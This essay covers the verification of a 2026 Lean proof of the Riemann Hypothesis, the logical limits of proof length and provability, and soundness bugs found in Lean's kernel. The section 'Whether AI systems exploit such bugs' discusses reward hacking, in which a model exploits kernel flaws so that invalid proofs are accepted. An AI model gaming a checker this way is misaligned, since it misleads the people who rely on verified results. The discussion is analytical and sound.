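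After months of work with Claude, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge made a proof of the hypothesis public on 20 November 2026. The other main theorems are four statements about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The release consisted of 175,187 Lean files, totalling 17,374,215 lines, and a four-page note that doesn't contain the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge didn't publish a paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee who read fifty pages a day would need almost fourteen years to finish.

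Other people began checking it the same day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who edits a number theory journal, compiled the code and exported the finished proof as a data file of 61.6 gigabytes. Several checkers then went through it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded these results on 20 November:

| Check | Finished (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|---|
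| Lean compiles the source | 16:43 | No errors in 175,187 modules |
| Lean's kernel rechecks each compiled module | about 18:17 | Accepted all of them |
| nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, checks the export | 19:05 | Accepted, after 27 min 42 s on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche, a checker with its own correctness proof, checks the export | 21:19 | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations, after 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
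| Carneiro's lean4lean checks each compiled module | about 21:55 | Accepted all of them, five only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |

A declaration is a single item such as a definition or a theorem, and Lean generates many of them automatically. Other tools gave slightly different totals, all just under 1.5 million.

Not every run ended in acceptance. Older copies of con-leche and of a similar checker, con-ron, gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition that the proof uses. The newer con-leche did support it, but in *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes having only just created con-leche when the proof came out. Lean's kernel, which can use only one thread, was still checking the export when Sutherland updated the log at 22:05.

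In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof are correct. Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers had accepted the export, and dozens of people had compiled the code. The certification followed four questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier on the Xena blog, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Buzzard asked whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

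Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo independently repeated the main checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the compilation, the axiom list, the kernel's recheck and nanoda all finished without errors on 21 November. The five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Someone without a university cluster can also do much of this. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, compiled the source in 52 hours on a 20-core virtual machine. Sutherland's exported file makes compiling unnecessary, and con-leche can check it in under four minutes on a 64-thread server with about 50 gigabytes of memory.

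By coincidence, a second proof of the hypothesis appeared within hours of the first, in a draft of more than 900 pages that Alessandro Masullo had written in ordinary mathematical prose, without AI. According to Torres, readers using AI models soon reported problems in it. Four days after the release, Williams wrote that mathematicians were still working through the draft. By then, the correctness of the formal proof was no longer in question, although it was much longer.

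### An objection from reading the proof

Schiller was responding to a critic named Nielsen, who had read the code from the main theorem downwards. Nielsen found that one condition, apparently meant to be about geometry, was defined as `True`, so every object satisfies it. Nielsen concluded that the archive "does not contain a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis".

Schiller traced all 1,478,219 items that the main theorem depends on and confirmed that the empty condition is among them. The proof establishes the condition once and then passes it to later steps. Schiller found no later step that takes the condition apart to get information from it, but could not rule out every other use.

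Whatever that search found, an empty condition somewhere in the Riemann proof can't make the conclusion false if every step follows by the rules. At most, it means that some steps are unnecessary. Suppose a certificate contains two facts, `True` and 5 = 2 + 3, and someone uses it to prove 5 = 2 + 3. The first fact adds nothing, but the proof is valid because the second is enough.

Nielsen read the proof as one would read a paper, expecting each intermediate notion to mean something. That is a sensible way to look for mistakes in prose, where a meaningless step often hides a missing one, but this proof was formal, and the kernel would have rejected it if a step were missing.

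### The same theorems in 76,000 lines

The original proof's 17 million lines are a poor measure of how sophisticated it is. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted much shorter proofs of the same five theorems. The compact edition has 112,827 lines, about 76,000 of them code, and is roughly 150 times shorter than the original. A readable edition is several times longer than the compact one. Rubinstein finished checking the compact edition the next day. All six kernels that come with Lean accepted it in a five-hour run.

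Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *Pruned or Rewritten?*, investigated what had happened to the other lines. They compared the Lean community's copy of the readable edition with a version of the original that about two hundred volunteers had tidied up and reduced to 14.6 million lines. Of the 26,018 declarations in the readable edition, only 47 matched one in the volunteers' version by name and statement, and nine of those were the main theorems and their definitions, which had to stay the same. Deleting everything in the volunteers' version that the five theorems do not depend on would have shortened its declarations by only 2.8 percent.

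The short version is therefore a new text, and it reaches the same theorems through a very different set of small steps. Most of the original's length came from how Claude and Alpöge first wrote the argument rather than from what the theorem requires. This fits well with Commons and Miller's distinction between horizontal and vertical complexity, since the length fell by a factor of 150 while the theorems stayed the same. According to the new version's documentation, no mathematician has read it through.

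### What follows for reasoning of any sophistication

The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, interviewed by the Simons Foundation for *From Trust to Verification*, observes that Lean certifies 17 + 18 = 35 the same way it certifies any other theorem. The kernel has no separate procedure for advanced work. Nobody added a rule of inference to Lean for the Riemann hypothesis. The new ideas in the proof, whatever they turn out to be, consist of definitions and lemmas, which the kernel checked with the same rules it uses for simple arithmetic.

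These proofs do not seem low on Commons's scale, where crossing existing paradigms counts as the highest order. Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by connecting elliptic curves with modular forms, two subjects that had once seemed almost unrelated. Tao said in March 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis probably needed a connection of that sort, or that "a new type of mathematics has to be created". Williams cautions that the proof is too long and too rough to judge yet how new its ideas are. But the argument needs only Fermat's Last Theorem. If its proof belongs near the top of the scale, then a program that belongs at the bottom has checked reasoning from near the top. Sophistication alone does not stop a mathematical argument from being broken into checkable steps.

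One might object that the list of successes is a biased sample, because arguments that resist formalization never get onto it. The obvious candidate for such an argument is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof, posted in 2012, of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about sums of whole numbers. In 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap at one corollary, and Mochizuki replied that they had misread the argument. The journal of Mochizuki's own institute published the proof in 2021, with Mochizuki excluded from the decision, and according to Fukui the mathematical community has still not accepted it. A believer in the stage argument might see this as reasoning that only people at the right level can judge.

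When mathematicians ask how one line of a proof follows from the one before, they expect the author to fill in smaller steps until the doubt is gone. If nobody can, they conclude that the proof has a gap, however deep its ideas are, as Fukui did with the magic square. The objection is therefore partly right. Formalization succeeds so widely in mathematics because mathematicians only call an argument a proof if somebody could, in principle, expand it this way. Judges, historians and doctors accept many arguments that nobody knows how to expand like this, and the formal proofs of 2026 are not evidence that anyone could.

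## Limits of length and of logical strength

Even if a checker never made a mistake, nobody could give it a proof of every true statement. Some true statements have proofs that are too long to write down, and others do not follow from the axioms at all.

### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In 1936 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that the length of a proof can depend enormously on the system in which people write it. Peano arithmetic, the usual set of first-order axioms for the whole numbers, gives a good example. Gödel had found a way to number formulas and proofs, so that a sentence about numbers can also describe proofs, including proofs of itself. One can therefore write this in the language of arithmetic:

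> This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols.

A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, which is more zeros than there are atoms in the observable universe. If the sentence had such a short proof in Peano arithmetic, the sentence would be false. Checking that proof within Peano arithmetic would then prove the sentence false, so Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, there is no short proof, and the sentence is true.

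Peano arithmetic can nevertheless prove it. Only finitely many strings have fewer than a googolplex symbols, so a proof could go through them all and show that none is a proof of the sentence. That would take at least a googolplex symbols, while the argument in the previous paragraph took a few lines. The short argument assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it can't be carried out inside Peano arithmetic. Adding that assumption as an axiom makes a short formal proof possible.

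Gödel's theorem is more general. First-order arithmetic can express statements about all numbers, second-order arithmetic also about all sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic also about all sets of such sets, and so on. Ketland (2005) states the theorem in *Some more curious inferences*: for any computable function g, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many sentences whose shortest proof at one order is longer than g(l), where l is the length of the shortest proof at the next order up. Gödel pointed out that moving up an order makes new theorems provable and also shortens infinitely many existing proofs "by an extraordinary amount".

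### Boolos's curious inference

The googolplex sentence is artificial. In "A Curious Inference" (1987), the American logician George Boolos gave an example that most people can see is valid. It has five premises:

1. f(n, 1) = s(1), for every n
2. f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x))), for every x
3. f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x)), for every n and x
4. D(1)
5. if D(x), then D(s(x)), for every x

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)), where 5 is short for s(s(s(s(1)))).

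If s means "the next number" and D is any property, premises 4 and 5 mean that 1 has the property and that if a number has it, so does the next. The first three premises define a function f that grows extremely fast. f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a tower of x 2s, each the exponent of the one below, so f(3, 4) is 65,536. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 2s, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

The conclusion seems obvious, since every whole number has the property and f(5, 5) is a whole number. But first-order logic can only generalize about things, not about sets or properties of things, so it cannot use this argument. The direct proof applies premise 5 repeatedly, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on up to f(5, 5). According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), a first-order system without lemmas needs about f(5, 5) steps. Boolos proved that an ordinary textbook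 system, which allows lemmas, still needs at least f(4, 4) symbols. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, quotes Boolos's conclusion that no "actual or conceivable creature or device" could write them all down.

Second-order logic adds the comprehension principle, by which any condition that one can state determines a set of exactly the things that satisfy it. With this principle the proof fits on a page. In Ketland's version it goes roughly like this:

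1. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains s(x). Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set.
2. N is itself inductive, and every inductive set contains all of N. So to show that everything in N meets some condition, it is enough to show that the things meeting it form an inductive set.
3. If y is in N, so is f(1, y). This holds for y = 1, because f(1, 1) is s(1). If it holds for y, it holds for s(y), because f(1, s(y)) is only two steps beyond f(1, y).
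4. Suppose that for some x, f(x, y) is in N for every y in N. Then the same is true of s(x). First, f(s(x), 1) is s(1), which is in N. Next, if f(s(x), y) is in N, then f(s(x), s(y)) equals f(x, f(s(x), y)) by premise 3, and this is in N by the supposition about x.
5. So f(x, y) is in N whenever x and y are. Since 5 is in N, f(5, 5) is too.
6. By premises 4 and 5, the things with property D form an inductive set, which must contain all of N. Therefore f(5, 5) has property D.

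The proof never calculates the size of f(5, 5). Ketland divided it into fourteen lemmas, and Isabelle's automatic tools quickly proved each one. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022) reports that automatic provers could even discover the lemmas once people had supplied suitable definitions. According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, the definition of "inductive" is enough, and the provers then finish in milliseconds.

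### What a new concept costs the checker

This example supports the stage theorist more strongly than anything in the history of formalization. The concept of an inductive set combines an endless series of separate steps into a single idea, much as Commons requires of a higher-order action. Without a concept like this, nobody can reach the conclusion in practice. In *A Lost Proof*, Benzmüller and Kerber describe the first-order proof as arguing "at too low a level".

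Boolos also thought that people cannot be using a first-order derivation to see that the inference is valid, because they see it so quickly. In Ketland's more everyday example, 100 people in a room each live in one of the 99 houses on a street, so at least two of them share a house. Anyone can see this, but Ketland estimates that the shortest derivation in first-order logic, without any mathematics of numbers or sets, would probably have more than 100 million symbols.

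A judge who accepted only first-order steps could not check Boolos's inference, even one step at a time, because there would be too many steps. The judge can overcome this by also accepting the comprehension principle, which adds one line to the clerk's card, and does not have to invent the concept of an inductive set. To check a use of the principle, the clerk confirms that the condition is a well-formed formula and that the author has substituted it correctly.

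Lean's kernel doesn't need the extra line. In Lean a property is a function that takes a thing and returns a proposition, and the rule for "every number" also covers "every property". The induction rule for the natural numbers already used this, since it holds for any property P.

A shorter proof does not always require stronger assumptions about numbers. Ketland mentions ACA₀, a second-order extension of Peano arithmetic that proves the same first-order sentences about numbers, some with vastly shorter proofs. The new concepts change only which of these sentences people can prove in a reasonable space.

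### Decomposition in principle and in practice

Herbert Simon described a similar situation in the sciences. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he argued that the whole of a complex system is more than the sum of its parts in a practical sense, because someone who knows all the parts and the laws of their interaction may still find it hard to infer what the whole will do. An "in-principle reductionist" can therefore also be a "pragmatic holist".

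Simon's distinction fits Boolos's example well. A reductionist is right that the inference decomposes into first-order steps, because the long derivation exists as a mathematical object, but a holist is right that this decomposition is useless. The decomposition people can use relies on a concept that the premises do not mention.

Simon also used a story about two watchmakers to explain why intermediate units matter. Each makes watches with 1,000 parts. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever the phone rings. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If there is a one percent chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. Lemmas play a similar role in proofs to Hora's units, because later proofs can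 reuse them.

Good lemmas are not always available. For some theorems, the only known proof is a huge search through cases.

### Proofs too large to read

You can colour the numbers from 1 to 4 red or blue so that no sum a + b = c has all its numbers in one colour (a and b may be the same), but you cannot do this for the numbers from 1 to 5. Say 1 is red. Then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

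Five colours are enough to reach 160. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) proves that they cannot reach 161. The reasoning is of the same kind, carried out by a program called a SAT solver, which searches for a way to satisfy a long list of simple conditions and, if there is none, can produce a proof of that. This proof takes up more than two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. The search took over 14 years of processor time, and a formally verified checker took about 36 more to check the result.

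The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether one can colour the whole numbers with two colours so that no a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) found in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. There are far too many colourings to try one at a time (the number of them has more than 2,300 digits), so the researchers split the problem into a million cases, which 800 processors solved in about two days. The proof is almost 200 terabytes long, and the researchers call such proofs, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information".

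Each step is simple, however. A typical one might conclude "x or y" from "x or y or z" and "x or y or not z". *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that a certified checker confirmed all million cases, using 2,608 days of processor time but never more than 67 megabytes of memory. This is close to a pure case of what Commons and Miller call horizontal complexity, yet the checker only had to hold a minute part of the proof at any time. *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) calls searches of this sort "finite in principle, yet far beyond the reach of human verification in practice". That is true of checking by hand, but people can verify such searches with a computer cluster.

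If Lean's kernel turns such a proof into a theorem by replaying the search step by step, the proof term grows with the search until the computer runs out of memory. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) presents a tool that instead runs a verified checker as compiled code and records the result as an additional axiom, so the compiler must also be trusted. The tool checks the proof while the solver is still producing it, so nobody has to store it. Szeider used it to bring 174 terabytes of proof into Lean for the empty-hexagon problem, the problem of how many points in a plane guarantee an empty six-sided figure among them.

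If nobody stores the proof, anyone who doubts the theorem has to repeat the search. Even a stored proof can become unavailable. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte archive from which others could regenerate the Pythagorean proof, but Szeider reports that the link no longer worked by August 2026.

Ordinary Lean projects are also becoming very large. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), mentions a project on a theorem in information theory that has more than 50 million lines, about three times as many as the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some members of the Lean community are proposing libraries of over a billion lines. According to de Moura, the current method of rechecking projects with independent kernels cannot handle that size, so Lean's developers are working on more compact files and on checkers that can process a project incrementally.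 Better engineering can help with checking a billion lines, but not with checking a proof of f(4, 4) symbols.

### Truths that the axioms do not reach

Gödel's best-known result, from 1931, comes from leaving out the length limit:

> This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic.

If Peano arithmetic proved this sentence, it would again be inconsistent. So if it is consistent, it does not prove the sentence, which is therefore true. This time there is no long proof that checks every possible proof one by one, because there are infinitely many to check.

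Adding the sentence as a new axiom does not solve the problem, since the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, if a set of axioms is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, and a program can recognize which sentences are axioms, then some truths of arithmetic do not follow from it. The condition about the program is essential because without it, one could declare every truth about numbers to be an axiom. No program could then check whether a line in a proof was an axiom.

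The second incompleteness theorem follows from the first. The argument above shows that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then Gödel's sentence is true, and this implication is itself provable in Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic could also prove its own consistency, it would prove Gödel's sentence, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

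Goodstein's theorem shows that the problem is not confined to sentences about proofs. Take a whole number and write it in base 2, with any exponents in base 2 as well. Change every 2 to a 3, then subtract 1. Write the result in base 3 in the same way, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1, and continue. Starting from 3 gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, the numbers grow:

| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
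|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The terms of the Goodstein sequence starting from 4 grow for a very long time but eventually fall to 0, after a number of steps that has more than 120 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that such a sequence reaches 0 from any starting number.

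The last column of the table shows why. ω is the first infinite ordinal, a kind of number that comes after all the whole numbers. Changing the base leaves the entry in this column the same, and subtracting 1 always makes it smaller. Ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever, so the sequence must end.

In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. It can prove that the Goodstein sequence from any particular starting number ends, but a single proof for all starting numbers would require reasoning about ordinals with towers of ω of any height. Gerhard Gentzen had used the same ordinals in 1936 to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and if Peano arithmetic could prove Goodstein's theorem, it could also prove its own consistency.

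In Boolos's example, the new concept made a proof shorter. Here, no first-order proof of any length exists from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, so a judge who accepts only such proofs can confirm each individual case of the theorem but cannot confirm the theorem itself.

### How strong Lean's theory is

Lean's theory is much stronger than Peano arithmetic and can prove Goodstein's theorem. Logicians measure its strength against ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, together with inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that ZFC's ways of building bigger sets, such as collecting all the subsets of a set, cannot reach it from smaller sets. If one exists, the sets below it satisfy all of ZFC's axioms, so ZFC must be consistent. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) explains that, by Gödel's second theorem, ZFC therefore cannot prove that one exists.

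In Lean, this strength comes largely from universes. Every type belongs to a universe, which belongs to the next universe, and so on without end. Carneiro (2026) states in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* that n + 2 universes with an axiom of choice are enough to reproduce ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals. In an online Lean community discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2021), Carneiro gave the exact strength of the whole system. Lean with its usual axioms is consistent if and only if ZFC is consistent with the added assumptions, one for each whole number n, that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals.

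Two systems can be equally consistent and still prove different theorems. If ZFC is consistent, so is ZFC with the extra axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", but that axiom would then be false. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, therefore compared the theorems themselves and showed that Lean proves exactly the same sentences about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers as ZFC with those inaccessible cardinals. In their example, a mathematician who believes this set theory and sees a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, should accept the conjecture as true, and not merely conclude that Lean is free of contradictions.

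Lean's list of axioms gives little idea of this strength. In the 2026 paper, Carneiro proves in about 2,000 lines of Lean that if every proposition is either true or false, then ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) is consistent. Lean lists no axioms for the theorem. ZF cannot prove its own consistency, so the strength must come from the kernel's rules. Someone who trusts a theorem because its axiom list is empty still relies on rather strong assumptions.

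### Accepting an axiom

The kernel cannot help anyone decide whether to accept such assumptions. It would check proofs from the axiom "there is an inaccessible cardinal" just as well as proofs from the axiom "there is no inaccessible cardinal". If someone derived a contradiction from an axiom, the kernel could confirm that the axiom was inconsistent. Proving that an axiom was consistent would require assumptions that go beyond the system in question, and those would raise the same doubt. The checker con-leche, for example, has a proof of its own consistency, but de Moura points out that the proof assumes the consistency of the set theory it uses.

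People give informal reasons for accepting strong axioms. *The Principles of Probability* refers to the philosopher Penelope Maddy, who has surveyed many of them. One common argument starts from the idea that the universe of sets is too rich for any description to single it out. Whatever is true of the whole universe should then already be true of some set inside it. Applying this to the universe's closure under ZFC's operations gives an inaccessible cardinal. Many people find this argument plausible, but it is not a proof. Mathematicians also generally believe that ZFC is consistent, as *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) observes, although ZFC cannot settle the question.

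A defender of the stage argument could point out that adding to a system the statement that it is consistent produces a stronger system with its own consistency statement, and that this process never reaches a final system. Each new system includes a statement about the one before it, which makes it somewhat like a stage. A judge who cannot tell whether a new axiom is true also cannot tell whether the theorems that depend on it are true.

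The judge can still check that those theorems follow from the axiom. That leaves one sentence to assess instead of the millions of lines that depend on it, but this is useful only if the judge can assess that sentence. An axiom about some very large infinite size, proposed by a much better mathematician, might be as hard to evaluate as anything in the proof.

In practice this rarely comes up. Dean and Naibo regard ZFC, perhaps with a few axioms about very large infinite sizes, as more than enough for the core of contemporary mathematics. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's theory is often stronger than a theorem requires. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Buzzard insists that Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did not use inaccessible cardinals, while any proof in Lean is carried out in a theory with that strength. Removing the excess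 strength afterwards is apparently difficult, because universes occur everywhere in Lean.

One exception is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. It is independent of ZFC, and Carneiro notes in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) that it is independent of Lean's axioms too. There may be other exceptions in less exotic subjects. Heule and colleagues conjecture that for any number of colours, not just two, there is a point beyond which no colouring avoids a Pythagorean triple in a single colour. They consider it conceivable that this is true but that ZFC cannot prove it, because the only proofs for each number of colours are like their own and grow too quickly as colours are added. The conjecture would then resemble Goodstein's theorem, which is true but cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic.

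## Errors in the checker

A proof assistant's kernel is a program, and programs have bugs. Some bugs make the kernel reject valid proofs, which is a nuisance. A soundness bug makes the kernel accept an invalid proof, so a false statement can pass as a theorem.

### Why one false theorem is enough

It might seem that a bug in an obscure part of the kernel could only affect theorems about obscure subjects. In fact it can affect any theorem, because everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose that someone has proved both p and "not p", and let q be any statement at all:

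1. p is true, so "p or q" is true.
2. p is also false.
3. Since "p or q" is true and p is false, q must be true.

Lean derives any proposition from `False` more directly, through the rules it generates for types. The induction rule for numbers needs one input for each way of building a number. There is no way of building a proof of `False`, so the rule for `False` needs no such inputs, and its type is `False → q` for any proposition `q`. Someone with a proof of `False` could use this rule to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and use it again to prove that the hypothesis is false.

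A soundness bug in a kernel affects only the proofs that trigger it, so the kernel may never have accepted a false theorem. Once developers fix the bug, people can recheck all their old proofs. According to de Moura, the con-leche checker takes about 100 seconds to process all of Mathlib on eight threads.

Ordinary mathematical mistakes are much more common than soundness bugs. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. Buzzard reports on Xena that by mid-November a sign error had forced the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. He disagrees both with people who assume that any paper with Lean code is correct and with those who think Lean's soundness bug makes such code nearly worthless.

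### The bugs found in 2026

Soundness bugs in Lean used to be very rare. According to Carneiro, nobody ever reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. Lean 4's kernel does more of the work itself to save time, and some soundness bugs came in with the new features. Then AI models became good at finding bugs. Earlier in 2026, a search with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found seven soundness bugs in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. In July, people using newer models began to find them in Lean too.

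Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's checker with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. The bug allowed a malicious program to get any theorem accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's 2026 release notes, such a program could already do this in cruder ways. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs that might be dishonest. Comparator exports the proof and has a kernel check it separately from the author's code.

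Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lothar Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody had found an exception. Kumar's proof had no visible gaps, and both Lean's official kernel and the independent checker nanoda accepted it.

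On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. The official kernel skipped a check on part of one complicated kind of type definition. Nanoda made that check, but Kumar's week-old copy lacked a different check that nanoda's developers had just added. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

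This bug was more serious than Hulin's because it could also get a false theorem past Comparator. Ordinary users were unlikely to run into it, since Lean's elaborator would have caught the bad definition before it reached the kernel. Some people suggested restricting the kind of code that can bypass the elaborator. De Moura rejects this because the kernel has to reject bad input without anyone needing to trust the elaborator, and because an attacker could write the compiled files directly anyway.

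Daniel Selsam of OpenAI soon found more bugs by searching the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, which led to six fixes by the start of August. Lean's release notes for 10 August 2026 list three of these as fixes for soundness bugs, a fourth as a possible soundness fix and the other two as fixes for lesser problems. One of the soundness bugs could get past Comparator if it used only the official kernel. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all the mistakes Selsam found.

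A kernel can also be correct and still run on faulty software. In September the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean's editor displaying its usual check marks beside a very short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces this to a text-handling function in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The company found the fault while trying out AI code review with GPT-5.6. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, which Sutherland used two months later to compile the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland also checked the proof with nanoda, which does not use Lean's runtime.

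### Whether AI systems exploit such bugs

In these cases people set out to find or demonstrate bugs. It would be more worrying if an AI system, asked for a difficult proof, looked for a bug in the kernel instead. Slides by de Moura quote Terence Tao's warning that proof assistants must have no backdoors, because "reinforcement learning is just so good at finding these backdoors". Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding success. If success means that the kernel accepts the proof, a proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a real one.

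AI agents do not yet seem to exploit bugs in the checker on their own initiative. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and created con-leche, wrote in December 2026 that he had not seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to, only "publicity stunts where someone made it *look* as if the agent was sneaky". This is one well-placed person's experience, and a more capable system under more pressure to succeed might behave differently. De Moura's slides describe the kernel as the one thing that such systems "can't fake", but since July 2026 that claim can hold at most for a kernel without soundness bugs.

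### Paulson's objection

Lawrence Paulson of Cambridge, the creator of Isabelle, thinks the Collatz episode reveals a deeper problem with Lean's design. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

Paulson argues that storing proofs has not been worthwhile. Systems in the LCF tradition, such as Isabelle, do not need to store them. People who do store them argue that an independent program can check them again, but Paulson knew of no case in which this had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. In the Collatz case, the independent checker nanoda missed the error too.

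The other lesson is that Lean's kernel contains too much. The Collatz bug was in its handling of nested inductive types. The definition of an inductive type lists the ways to build its members, such as 0 and succ for the natural numbers. The type is nested if its definition also uses it inside another type, as when a family tree consists of a person and a list of smaller family trees. Lean's kernel accepts such definitions directly and generates the rules for reasoning about them, so a mistake in the code that does this can make the whole system inconsistent.

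Isabelle's standard logic, which is based on simple type theory, starts from much less. Software outside the kernel builds inductive types out of sets and functions, and proves that they obey the expected rules. If that software has a bug, the proof fails with an error message. Paulson admits that this is tedious, and borrows a phrase from Bertrand Russell, who wrote that postulating what one wants has the advantages of "theft over honest toil". For people who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, which have had fewer bugs than Isabelle, or Candle, a version of HOL Light with a correctness proof.

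### How well the objection holds up

De Moura's postmortem, published two days after Paulson's post, discusses many of the same issues without mentioning it. De Moura argues that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. It failed here because one of the programs, nanoda, was out of date, and the current version already had the missing check.

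Nanoda's results on Selsam's bugs strengthen this reply, because an independent checker rejected bad proofs that the official kernel would have accepted. This is close to the kind of case Paulson had never seen, but here people were looking for bugs and knew that the proofs were bad. A stronger example would be a second checker exposing a false theorem that somebody had believed.

Paulson has the stronger argument about the size of the kernel, and Lean's history supports him. Carneiro explains that Lean 3 translated nested definitions into simpler ones before they reached the kernel. Lean 4 moved this work into the kernel to make it faster, and the Collatz bug was in that code. In August Breitner published a tool that builds any inductive type from five basic ones and produces ordinary Lean proofs that the result obeys the right rules. Lean's developers have also started to revise the kernel's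 logic, partly to make checkers easier to write, and one developer is working on simpler kernels.

Stored proofs take up a lot of space, as Paulson's comparison implies, but they would let people check the Riemann proof with several programs without trusting the software that produced it. In an LCF-style system, a fault in the programming language's runtime, like the one Trail of Bits found in Lean's, could let untrusted code create theorems. There is a good case for keeping the proof and checking it elsewhere when whoever wrote the proof may be hostile.

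### Many independent checkers

After the July bugs, Lean's developers encouraged other people to write more checkers, and Comparator's public website began to run nanoda by default. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, compares how checkers perform. In late November 2026 it listed 36, including some written in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. Each was tested on 97 invalid proofs, many designed to expose particular mistakes that a checker could make. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97. Con-leche and con-ron rejected 94 and gave no result for the other three, because a checker may skip a test that uses features it does not support. Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof.

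Checkers are less independent than their number suggests. Carneiro's lean4lean also had the Collatz bug, because Carneiro copied the official kernel's structure when writing the part that handles inductive types. Programmers who start from the same documentation may also misunderstand it in the same way. And if Lean's logic itself were inconsistent, even perfectly written checkers would all accept a proof of `False`.

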